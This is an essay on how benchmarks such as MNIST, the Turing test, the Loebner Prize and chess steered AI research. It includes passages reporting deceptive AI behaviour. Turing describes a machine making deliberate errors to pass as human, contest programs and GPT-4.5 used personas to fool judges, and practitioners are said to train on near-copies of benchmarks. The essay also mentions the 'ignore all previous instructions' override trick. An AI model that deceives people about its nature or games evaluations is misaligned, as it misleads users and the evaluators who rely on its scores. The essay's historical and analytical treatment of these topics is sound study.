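# How benchmark choices shaped which AI capabilities were optimized

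## What a benchmark is and how it can direct research

A benchmark is a fixed task, with a scoring rule and either data or a procedure, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Machine learning researchers have worked this way since the late 1950s, and the practice became common in the late 1980s, according to an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. A handful of tests have drawn a large share of the field's effort. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should try to pass for a human in typed conversation. Researchers later worked on chess, transcribing speech, naming the objects in photographs (the ImageNet competition), sets of language exercises (GLUE), mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark, and winning the public's votes in contests between chatbots.

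AI systems became good at the tasks these benchmarks tested. It is harder to establish whether they improved because of the benchmarks, and the answer matters to anyone now choosing how to test whether an AI system is honest or behaves safely.

### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into a problem, a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998. The problem is to identify which digit, from 0 to 9, a small image shows. The dataset has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each with a correct answer, called its ground-truth label. The metric, which turns a system's behaviour into a number, is the share of test images it gets right. For some years, the leaderboard was a list on the website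 of Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST. A copy from February 1999 appears in *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. In that copy, the simplest method got 12.0% of the digits wrong and the best neural network 0.7%.

A smaller version fits on a page. Take five test images and two invented programs, one of which may decline to answer:

| Correct digit | Program A | Program B |
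|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | no answer |
| 4 | 4 | no answer |

In the notation of Freiesleben and Zezulka, the error of a program $f$ is an average over the evaluation set $D$:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell(f(x), y)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, and $\ell$ the penalty for one answer. If the penalty is 0 for the right digit and 1 for anything else, program A has an error of 1/5 and program B an error of 2/5, so A leads. If the same answers instead earn one point for a right digit, nothing for a blank and minus two for a wrong digit, A gets 4 − 2 = 2 points and B gets 3, so B leads. A developer who wants first place therefore has a reason to make B guess under the first rule and to make A leave some digits blank under the second.

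Five images are too few because a single answer moves accuracy by 20 percentage points. A score can predict performance on new images of the same kind if the test images are numerous, were drawn independently from one source, and had no influence on the program. Broader claims need more support. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a concrete problem, which is a dataset plus a metric, from the abstract task it stands for, such as "image classification". It describes a benchmark as a concrete problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on the abstract task. Much of the trouble with benchmarks starts with this inference from the concrete problem to the abstract task.

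### Four routes from a score to a research programme

Benchmarks direct research most visibly through funding and publication. Kenneth Church, a veteran of speech research, credited the shared tests that the US defence agency DARPA financed in the 1980s with making the work "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Sponsors could start and continue funding it because they could see progress on a plot. Similarly, Liao and colleagues observe that reviewers for journals and conferences usually judge a new method by whether it beats earlier ones on a held-out test. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) add in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a research community decides which tasks count through peer review and spending. A researcher whose idea helps with something no accepted benchmark covers has little to show a reviewer.

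Researchers also use scores to choose methods in the laboratory, long before a reviewer sees the work. Church recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. They refine and scale up the techniques that raise the score and drop the rest, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes. In the Netflix Prize, a contest from 2006 to 2009 to predict how subscribers would rate films, this kind of selection favored an existing method called matrix factorization. It gives every subscriber and every film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by combining the two lists. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendation in 1998, but nobody had clearly shown that it beat the usual approach of looking for similar users or films. During the contest, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions, all scored against the same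 hidden ratings, and the leaderboard made the method's advantage clear. Dehghani and colleagues point out that such an advantage tends to compound, because a winning method attracts more researchers, who tune it further and widen its lead.

Benchmarks also influence, less obviously, what goes into the training data. Developers of language models filter large collections of web text, and they usually judge a filter by training a model on what it keeps and checking the model's benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes this indirect influence explicit. Its method, BETR, measures how closely a sample of documents resembles example questions from benchmarks, then trains a small classifier to score the whole collection in the same way. In experiments with more than 500 models, matching the performance achieved with BETR took 2.1 times as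 much computing power with a strong existing filter, and 4.7 times as much with no filter. Scores rose on nine tasks out of ten. A version that targeted a different set of benchmarks also beat the existing filter, so the gain was partly general. Still, if selecting data that resembles benchmarks saves this much computing power, topics that no benchmark covers risk being left out.

A benchmark shapes research most directly when its metric, or a close copy of it, becomes the training signal. A program that marks mathematics answers right or wrong for a leaderboard can also issue rewards during training. In his post *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described such training as a major new stage in building language models in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also used it to explain a loss of trust in benchmarks. He argued that a computer can check the answers to almost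 any benchmark, so laboratories can build similar practice problems and train on them. This is one practitioner's account, and he gave no measurements to support it.

These channels work at different speeds. A funding round takes a year or more and a laboratory trial perhaps an hour, while a training run can apply the metric at every update without anyone checking. Faster feedback gives people fewer chances to notice when the score no longer reflects the ability it is meant to measure.

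### Steering, recording and gaming

A benchmark steers research when it affects which methods and abilities researchers work on. A rising score does not show that this has happened. If computers had become faster, and programs that people wrote for other purposes had improved at MNIST as a by-product, the leaderboard would have recorded progress without influencing what researchers worked on.

Gaming a benchmark raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers often score machine translations with BLEU, a metric that counts the short word sequences a program's output shares with a human translation. Converting text to lower case does not improve a translation, but Liao and colleagues report that choices like this can together move a BLEU score by as much as 1.8 points. The top two entries on one translation leaderboard were 0.14 points apart. Scores can also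 be inflated unintentionally. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, have duplicates among the training images, and removing the duplicates lowers model performance by up to 14% in relative terms.

A benchmark can direct research even when nobody games it. Suppose a laboratory spends five years on handwriting recognition because that is the accepted test, and its programs do learn to read handwriting. The scores reflect a real ability, but the laboratory may have missed out on more valuable work, which wouldn't appear on any leaderboard.

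It is unclear how common gaming is among current language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's general capability twice, once from benchmarks that laboratories had optimized for and once from benchmarks that they had not. It then compares the difference between these estimates with the differences that appear when the benchmarks are split in half at random. It found no statistically significant evidence of optimizing for benchmarks or selective reporting. This seems to conflict with Karpathy's account, but they could both be right, since practice on near-copies of a test may build some real skill. The method could also easily miss steering. If the whole field favored problems with short checkable answers, and both groups of benchmarks consisted of such problems, the two estimates would rise together.

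### Validity, Goodhart's law and saturation

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark for language models, in terms of a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering grade-school word problems) and a metric (an exact match with the correct answer). A benchmark can fail because the task represents the phenomenon poorly or because the metric is a poor measure of success at the task. For instance, contestants sit the American school competition AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how it handles large numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed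 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Psychologists check construct validity partly by comparing tests with one another. Two reasoning tests should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and a reasoning test should agree less closely with a test of something else, such as offensive language (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applies both checks to 56 benchmarks, notes that agreement with an older test proves little if nobody validated the older test. The study therefore compares each benchmark with whole groups of benchmarks said to measure the same concept or a different one.

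External validity is the degree to which a result on one benchmark holds for other data and settings. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure and ran existing models on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, which *Datasets* equates to about five years of progress in the field. But the models kept almost the same order, which shows that a benchmark's rankings can have good external validity even when its raw scores have very little.

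Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimize for it. For example, a student who crams from past papers may outscore a better student who has not seen them. In older machine learning, the effect was surprisingly weak. Researchers reused the test sets of MNIST, ImageNet and the Netflix Prize for years, yet the studies that Liao and colleagues collected found little or no overfitting, which is when scores depend on quirks of the particular test items. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the newer, more accurate models lost less accuracy than the old ones, even though their designers had been exposed to the original test the longest.

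Hardt expects the problem to be worse for language models. They are trained on so much of the internet that outsiders cannot tell how much each model's training prepared it for a given test, which could make even the rankings unreliable. Hardt proposes training every model on the same test-relevant data just before comparing them.

A benchmark can also stop distinguishing the best systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top systems can no longer be separated statistically and their scores approach the highest level any system has reached. If the top systems are inseparable but score well below a ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. The saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. To keep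 very large benchmarks from dominating, the paper uses the square root of the number of questions as the effective size of the test. A benchmark with 10,000 questions therefore has an effective size of 100. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the standard error is about 3.4 points, $R$ is about 0.6, and the index is 0.70, the level at which the paper starts to class saturation as high.

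By this index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated. Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference to saturation, but the comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks did this. Saturation can mean that the systems have mastered the task, as with MNIST, where the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy. Whether or not they have mastered it, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to choose between methods, and they often replace it with a harder one.

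### What would show that a benchmark steered research

A good case that a benchmark steered research must show that researchers changed direction after it appeared, for example by moving from one family of methods to another. Higher scores aren't enough, since scores can rise without such a change. The case must also rule out other explanations, of which hardware is a common one. Dehghani and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's argument that some ideas win because they happen to suit the chips and software available at the time. Faster chips might have pushed the field towards large neural networks whatever benchmark researchers used.

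It is hardest to find out what a different benchmark would have selected. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) came close to testing this in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset with as many categories and images as the ImageNet competition, but took the images from noisy web pages, used no human labellers, and chose categories that have little to do with ImageNet's or with each other. They then trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, which suggests that a benchmark built from different images would have selected the same ones.

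*The Benchmark Lottery*, by contrast, found that the top-ranked model can depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. Dehghani and colleagues compared more than 55 models on the eight language tasks of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first.

I do not need the two results to conflict.

The nine network designs differed greatly in accuracy, while many of the SuperGLUE models were variations on one design, so small differences between tasks could change their ranking. *ImageNot* still tests picture labelling, so it cannot show what would have happened if the field had pursued another goal. It also tested only designs that had already succeeded, leaving out methods that researchers had dropped because they did badly on ImageNet.

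Any benchmark raises four questions: what its scoring rewarded, what it left out, what carried over to other settings, and whether it caused the change in research. MNIST rewarded identifying a single digit that its makers had already centred and scaled. It left out finding the digit on an envelope, and it contained hardly any of the illegible scrawls that made an older US Postal Service collection harder. In the early 2000s kernel methods, a family of techniques that includes support vector machines, briefly held the top MNIST scores, but that lead did not carry over to ImageNet, where neural networks were clearly better. *Datasets* names the strong results of support vector machines on digit benchmarks as one reason interest in neural networks declined in the 1990s. This is plausible, but *Datasets* does not compare what happened with what researchers would have pursued if the decade's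 standard test had been larger and messier.

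## The imitation game and the goal of seeming human

In the imitation game, a machine succeeds by leading a human interrogator to the wrong answer. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer the interrogator's questions by teleprinter, and the interrogator tries to decide which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. He then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

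Turing meant this question to replace "Can machines think?". He argued that if the answer to that depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he found absurd. The game's typed answers hide a machine's body and voice, which he considered irrelevant to its intellect, and the interrogator can ask about almost any subject. He accepted that a machine might lose because it thought very differently from a person, but he saw no need to worry about this if a machine could be built that played well.

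Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Organisers of later contests treated this as a pass mark, though Turing did not call it one. He was asking whether any imaginable computer could do well at the game, not proposing a contest with the computers of his day.

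### A score made of judges' mistakes

Turing's sample dialogue shows what this kind of scoring rewards. When the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness declines and claims never to have been able to write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would expose it.

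So evasion, slowness and error can all raise the score. The test measures whether a judge believes the program is human, and a program can encourage that belief by copying people's weaknesses as well as their strengths. An invented personality also helps, because it changes which failures a judge will excuse. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby tested PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient, by giving psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with the program and with real patients. They did no better than chance at identifying the program. Critics attributed this to the role, since people expect a paranoid patient to give unresponsive and irrelevant answers. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, replied with a parody in which he claimed that a typewriter connected to nothing would perfectly simulate a patient who never responds.

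### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, turned the game into an annual contest. The first took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, with the computer scientist Stuart Shieber as a referee. Shieber (1994) recounts in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the organising committee knew no program could pass as human under open questioning. It therefore limited each conversation to one topic, which the contestant chose, and told the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". It recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special knowledge of computers. Each judge talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes apiece, ranked all eight from least to most human, and marked the point in the ranking where the humans seemed to begin. The program with the best average rank won $1,500.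 Loebner had reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test.

Joseph Weintraub won with a program whose chosen topic was "whimsical conversation". Five of the ten judges took it for a person. It often repeated a judge's own words with the pronouns swapped, as ELIZA had done, and the results were often ungrammatical. On any other topic this would have looked like a malfunction, but nonsense could pass for whimsy. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win. When he asked Weintraub how to unmask the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish, which the rules did not allow, to see whether the program would repeat it later.

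Three judges also made the opposite mistake, taking Cynthia Clay, a human who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one did so because she knew too much. The scoring form may have caused a few of the errors. The committee had told judges to expect at least two humans, and equipment failures left exactly two, so any judge who rated a human as a computer also had to rate a computer as a human. The contest's director, Robert Epstein, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

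Weintraub's program won the first three contests. It sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at the speed of a human typist. Loebner later dropped the limit on topics, which he called a "horrible rule" in a letter to the online magazine Salon (2003), but personas remained useful. *Human-Computer Conversation*, an article on the history of chatbots, describes the 1998 winner as a program that played a 14-year-old girl using the web to call for help from a desert island where she was a castaway. The 1997 winner, CONVERSE, expressed strong views on President Clinton's guests at the White House the night before. Contest rules also controlled typing speed so that programs would not give themselves away by typing too fast.

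The best-known contest of this kind was a separate event that the University of Reading held at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. The organisers, who had turned Turing's forecast into a 30% threshold, announced that it had passed the Turing test. The character's age and nationality gave judges a reason to excuse the gaps in its knowledge and its awkward English.

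Shieber objected to the Loebner Prize mainly because it came too early. He imagined a yearly prize, starting in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. Someone wins the first contest with springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next one, nobody has time to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the prize committee announces that the science of flight has made little progress. Epstein had concluded much the same about AI after the 1991 contest, and Shieber thought he was wrong. Researchers had made progress on narrower problems, but none of it yet gave a contestant an advantage in open conversation.

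Shieber contrasted this with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, established in 1959 and won in 1977. By 1959 scientists already understood the aerodynamics and materials, so only difficult engineering remained. He argued that a prize works when its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond current technology. He doubted that a simplified imitation game could meet these conditions, because the easier versions reward incidental tricks.

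Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that he had insisted on an annual award precisely so that contestants could pursue long-term ideas, knowing there would be another prize the following year. He argued that the weakness of the early winners would encourage others to enter. Even research on springs might prove useful, he added, and might have spared Mozart a painful coach ride to Vienna. He also wanted to develop the test itself, which philosophers had debated for decades without trying it.

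The last point is fair, since the contest did show how easily rules and personas could sway judges. His reply about long-term work is weaker. An annual prize guarantees another contest, but each award still depends only on that year's ranking, so an unfinished system for understanding language would lose to a program with a finished set of jokes. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) reports that nobody had won the main prize in the 25 years since the first contest.

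### The case that the test harmed AI

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 conference paper, Hayes and Ford objected more broadly to imitation as a goal for AI, however well the contest was run. They argued that to win, a machine must monitor the impression it makes, hide any inhuman talent and persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine. Researchers who succeeded would have built "an artificial con artist". The game also gives researchers little help along the way, since a machine that seems human in 90% of its remarks will still nearly always lose.

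Hayes and Ford's evidence that the Turing test had done harm was the way people talked about AI. They quoted a 1993 textbook that defined the field as building a system that could reliably pass the test. Expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge in one narrow area, were selling well, yet people called them "brittle" because they failed outside that area. Hayes and Ford thought nobody would criticize any other machine for this. They compared imitating people to building an aeroplane with a beak and feathers, and noted that flight advanced quickly once engineers stopped copying birds.

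*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) replies that Hayes and Ford mistook a thought experiment for a plan. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing used the game to answer critics who doubted that a machine could ever master language, and he would have disqualified any machine built specifically to pass. Gonçalves cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it cheating to arrange a machine's education to produce a form fixed in advance. This remark is good evidence that Turing hoped for machines that learned, but it is harder to reconcile with the passage in his 1950 paper about a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. Whatever Turing intended, once people ran the game as a contest, the scoring could not distinguish machines that had learned from machines that relied on tricks.

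### Language models in the three-party game

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with modern systems. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for studies. They produced 1,023 usable games. Jones and Bergen tested two language models, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, and compared them with ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o. They delayed the systems' messages to imitate reading, thinking and typing.

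All the language models received a written prompt containing recent news and instructions to convince the interrogator they were human. In some games, the prompt also gave GPT-4.5 and Llama the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves off final full stops, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human.

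| System | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Hayes and Ford had complained that a machine passes the game when judges detect no difference, so it might pass simply because the judges were careless. ELIZA's low score partly answers this, since judges who were guessing would have picked it about half the time. Judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than the real person, so they were responding to some difference between the two. But they misinterpreted that difference, and the model fitted their idea of a human better than the humans did.

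The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without any change to the model. Jones and Bergen see little point in separating the model's achievement from the prompt writers', because developers could train the same manner into a model. That is reasonable for judging whether machines can now pass, but the gap matters a good deal for understanding what the test rewards. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models and keeping the combinations that fooled people most often. Kenneth Church described speech researchers selecting by score in the same way every hour, but here the score measured how often a model seemed human.

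Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict were the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did so. Familiarity with chatbots gave no consistent advantage. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

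They do not think superficial tricks can explain the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person each time. I find this only partly convincing, because that person was a stranger making small talk for a few minutes, and a judge who goes by punctuation and slang will apply that standard to both witnesses.

Whether a system passes also depends on the threshold and the format of the test. Jones and Bergen asked whether a system's score fell significantly below 50%, and by that standard only the two systems with personas passed in both groups. By the 30% threshold of the 2014 contest, GPT-4.5 and Llama would have passed overall without a persona, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, would have missed by three percentage points among the Prolific participants. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges talked to a single witness, with no human for comparison,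 and took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. In other researchers' three-party tests of older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

### Imitation, replacement and joint scoring

A machine that can pass for a person in conversation might also do that person's job. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) builds on this possibility, distinguishing automation, in which machines take over what people already do, from augmentation, in which they help people do new things. He argues that workers whom a machine can replace lose the bargaining power to insist on a share of the gains. The trap is that if wealth and political influence then collect among the machines' owners, everyone else may have no way to recover their position.

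Brynjolfsson thinks three groups have too much incentive to automate. Researchers like to copy human abilities because human performance proves that a task is possible and gives them a target. Managers find it simpler to swap a machine into an existing job than to reorganise the work, and labour is usually their largest cost. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He also thinks imitation aims too low. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job that existed in their time, they would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pottery, but they would not have had modern medicine.

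Only the first of these incentives has much to do with benchmarks, so even on Brynjolfsson's account a different test would leave the other two in place. Gonçalves doubts the distinction itself. A nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented the worker who operated it and displaced several others. He asks whether the machines in an Amazon warehouse augment the workers or the other way around. Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that the line can be hard to draw in practice, so he prefers broad measures such as training and tax changes to rules about particular technologies.

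Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, turned the argument into a proposal for benchmarks. They want more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and receive a joint score. A project page by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab writes the performance $Y$ of a team using model $i$ as

$$Y = f_i(K, L)$$

where $K$ is the computing budget, for instance in tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), and $L$ is the number of minutes of human time. Evaluators would also measure the person alone, $f_i(0, L)$, and the model alone, $f_i(K, 0)$, and could work out how much an extra minute of human time adds.

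Scoring models together with the people who use them can reverse a ranking. Suppose a person working alone solves 60 problems out of 100. Model A solves 80 alone and 82 with the person, perhaps because its reasoning is hard to check. Model B solves 70 alone and 90 with the person. An ordinary leaderboard would rank A first, and a joint one would rank B first. These numbers are invented, but *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which maximizing a system's standalone accuracy made human-AI teams perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

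Kulveit and colleagues make a similar proposal but put more weight on the abilities that joint scoring might encourage, such as asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty and helping a user learn. They suggest starting with real software problems and comparing people alone, AI alone and two ways of working together. They also note that recruiting people is slow and expensive, and that a team's score may depend heavily on who takes part, since participants vary, especially in their skill at using AI. Simulated users would be cheaper but would probably lack much of the fatigue, bias and variety of real ones. They therefore propose keeping solo benchmarks for quick screening and reserving full studies with people for systems close to release.

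A joint score on its own still rewards replacement, because a model that does all the work and ignores its partner can rank first. To avoid this, evaluators would have to rank models by how much the partnership adds. That amount may shrink towards zero or below as models improve, because a person who overrules a better-informed model makes the team worse. Joint scoring would then favor automation, unless its designers value human involvement for reasons other than performance.

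It is also unclear how far solo benchmarks have pushed AI towards replacing people. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which automatically classifies the tasks people bring to its models. It classed 52% as augmenting in 2026, up from 47% in 2025, so models that developers had tested mostly without people still assisted people in about half of these tasks. But the figures describe single tasks and, as with the knitting frame, don't measure whether an assisted worker's colleagues kept their jobs.

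### Whether the game steered mainstream research

The Loebner Prize clearly shaped its entrants' programs, but it had few entrants, and Shieber describes the first ones as almost all amateurs. He explains that AI researchers stayed away because trying to win would have taken time from advancing the field. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, publicly urged Loebner in 1995 to revoke his "stupid prize". According to Gonçalves, neither Minsky nor his fellow pioneer John McCarthy ever considered running a practical Turing test. Even Hayes and Ford, who thought the test harmful, admitted that colleagues would probably not take seriously anyone who named it as an immediate research goal.

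The game lacked most of the means by which a benchmark usually directs research. At least on this evidence, reviewers did not demand good results on it and laboratories did not tune their methods to it. It could still have influenced research as an idea. McCarthy and Minsky's generation defined the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, and Gonçalves traces that definition to Turing. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar habit in the convention that a problem counts as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. But researchers had other reasons to compare machines with people. Human performance is a familiar and convenient yardstick, and employers wanted to automate work long before 1950. No one can know how the field would have developed without Turing's paper, and there is much weaker evidence for the influence of a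 widely shared definition than for that of a leaderboard.

Today's chatbots probably sound human because of how they are trained, rather than because developers set out to win the imitation game. Language models learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote, so they pick up slang, small talk and evasive answers along with grammar and facts. Gonçalves himself attributes their command of language to learning from patterns of use. Developers then adjust the models' manner, partly by training on human approval. Even so, in 2025 GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA when given only basic instructions to pass as human. If OpenAI had been training its models to win the game, two cognitive scientists would probably not have needed to add a few lines about slang and punctuation.

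According to Gonçalves, Turing was content with chess as a first testing ground for machine intelligence until 1949, and he turned to language after critics dismissed chess as mere rule-following. But in chess, a program far from the best could show that it had improved by beating a slightly stronger opponent, and the imitation game offered no similar way to show progress.

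## Chess and the success of deep search

Chess has exact rules and an exact goal, so no judge has to interpret the result of a game. The mathematician Claude Shannon gave this exactness as his first reason for starting with chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He added that chess is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, that its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer, and that people generally think playing it well takes thought. He granted that a chess machine might have no practical importance, but he wanted to use it as a "wedge" for opening up other problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages and drawing logical deductions.

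Checkers and Go also have exact rules, but the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that chess prevailed largely because of the culture around it. Players had long recorded their games in a compact notation, so programmers had openings, endgames and complete games to test their programs on. Federations ran tournaments with settled rules and rated players by their wins and losses. Some employers looked for chess players when hiring, and many early programmers played chess, whereas Go had few players outside Asia.

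Chess also had prestige. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a machine that played chess well would apparently have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In today's terms, they were claiming that chess had construct validity as a test of intelligence. But they also required the machine to make good moves for the right reasons, which a tournament result cannot show, and they described their own program as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes".

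### Minimax, pruning and Shannon's two strategies

A perfect player would follow every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon put the number of such lines at about $10^{120}$, so a real program has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. He suggested a formula for the estimate, roughly

$$f = 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p - 0.5w + 0.1m$$

where each letter is White's count minus Black's: queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns, weak pawns and available moves. (A further term gives the king a value larger than everything else together.) If White has won a rook for a knight, has one more weak pawn than Black and can make five more moves, the estimate is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. White is better off by about two pawns.

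The program then assumes that White will pick the move with the highest value and that Black will answer with the reply that makes the value lowest. If $P_{ij}$ is the position after White's move $i$ and Black's reply $j$, White's best move has the value

$$\max_i \min_j f(P_{ij})$$

which gives the procedure its name, minimax. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program works through them from left to right:

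| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −2 | skipped | skipped | −2 or lower |
| C | +5 | +2 | +6 | +2 |

Move A is worth +1, because Black will choose the second reply. Black's first reply to B already limits White to −2. The other two replies can't raise B's value, and White can get +1 from A, so the program skips them. Move C is worth +2, so White plays it. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and John McCarthy and several others seem to have invented it independently. It never changes the chosen move, whatever the skipped positions are worth.

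Shannon distinguished two strategies for deciding which positions to examine. A Type A program considers every legal move to a fixed depth. A Type B program considers only moves that look promising, and follows forcing lines, such as exchanges of pieces, until the position settles. Both use minimax to compare the lines they examine. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, Type B's selection can discard the best move.

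Shannon expected a Type A program to be "both slow and a weak player". Looking three moves ahead for each side meant about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at a millionth of a second each. He contrasted this with an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a chess master chose a move after considering 44 positions. Shannon saw Type B's selection as a way to save time. He did not want to design a program "in our own image", though Ensmenger presents Type B as the strategy that imitated people. Shannon thought a computer should rely on calculation more than a person does, because it is fast and accurate but poor at recognizing patterns.

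Faster computers could search deeper in the same time. A chess position has about 38 legal moves, so each extra ply (one move by one side) multiplies the work of a full search by about 38. According to an essay by the Computer History Museum, alpha-beta pruning could cut this factor to about six, and sometimes to three. With a factor of six, a computer six times as fast can look one ply further in the same time, and one a thousand times as fast can look almost four plies further. *Computer Chess*, an early-1990s article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, estimated that an extra ply added up to 250 rating points, falling to about 100 for programs above master level. Because computer speed was growing exponentially, ratings rose roughly linearly, by about 40 points a year. The article extended this trend and projected that programs would reach the level of the best human players in 1997.

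A chess programmer with no new ideas could still expect to have a stronger program by waiting for a faster machine. Few other branches of AI could offer a sponsor that kind of progress.

### How full-width search won

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held its first computer chess tournament in 1970, with eight programs taking part (Marsland, 1990). A program from Northwestern University won that year and in each of the next three, according to its programmers' account in *Chess 4.5* (Slate and Atkin, 1988). It won all three of its games in both 1971 and 1972, then won three and drew one in 1973, when the field had grown to 12 programs (Wall, *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, 2020).

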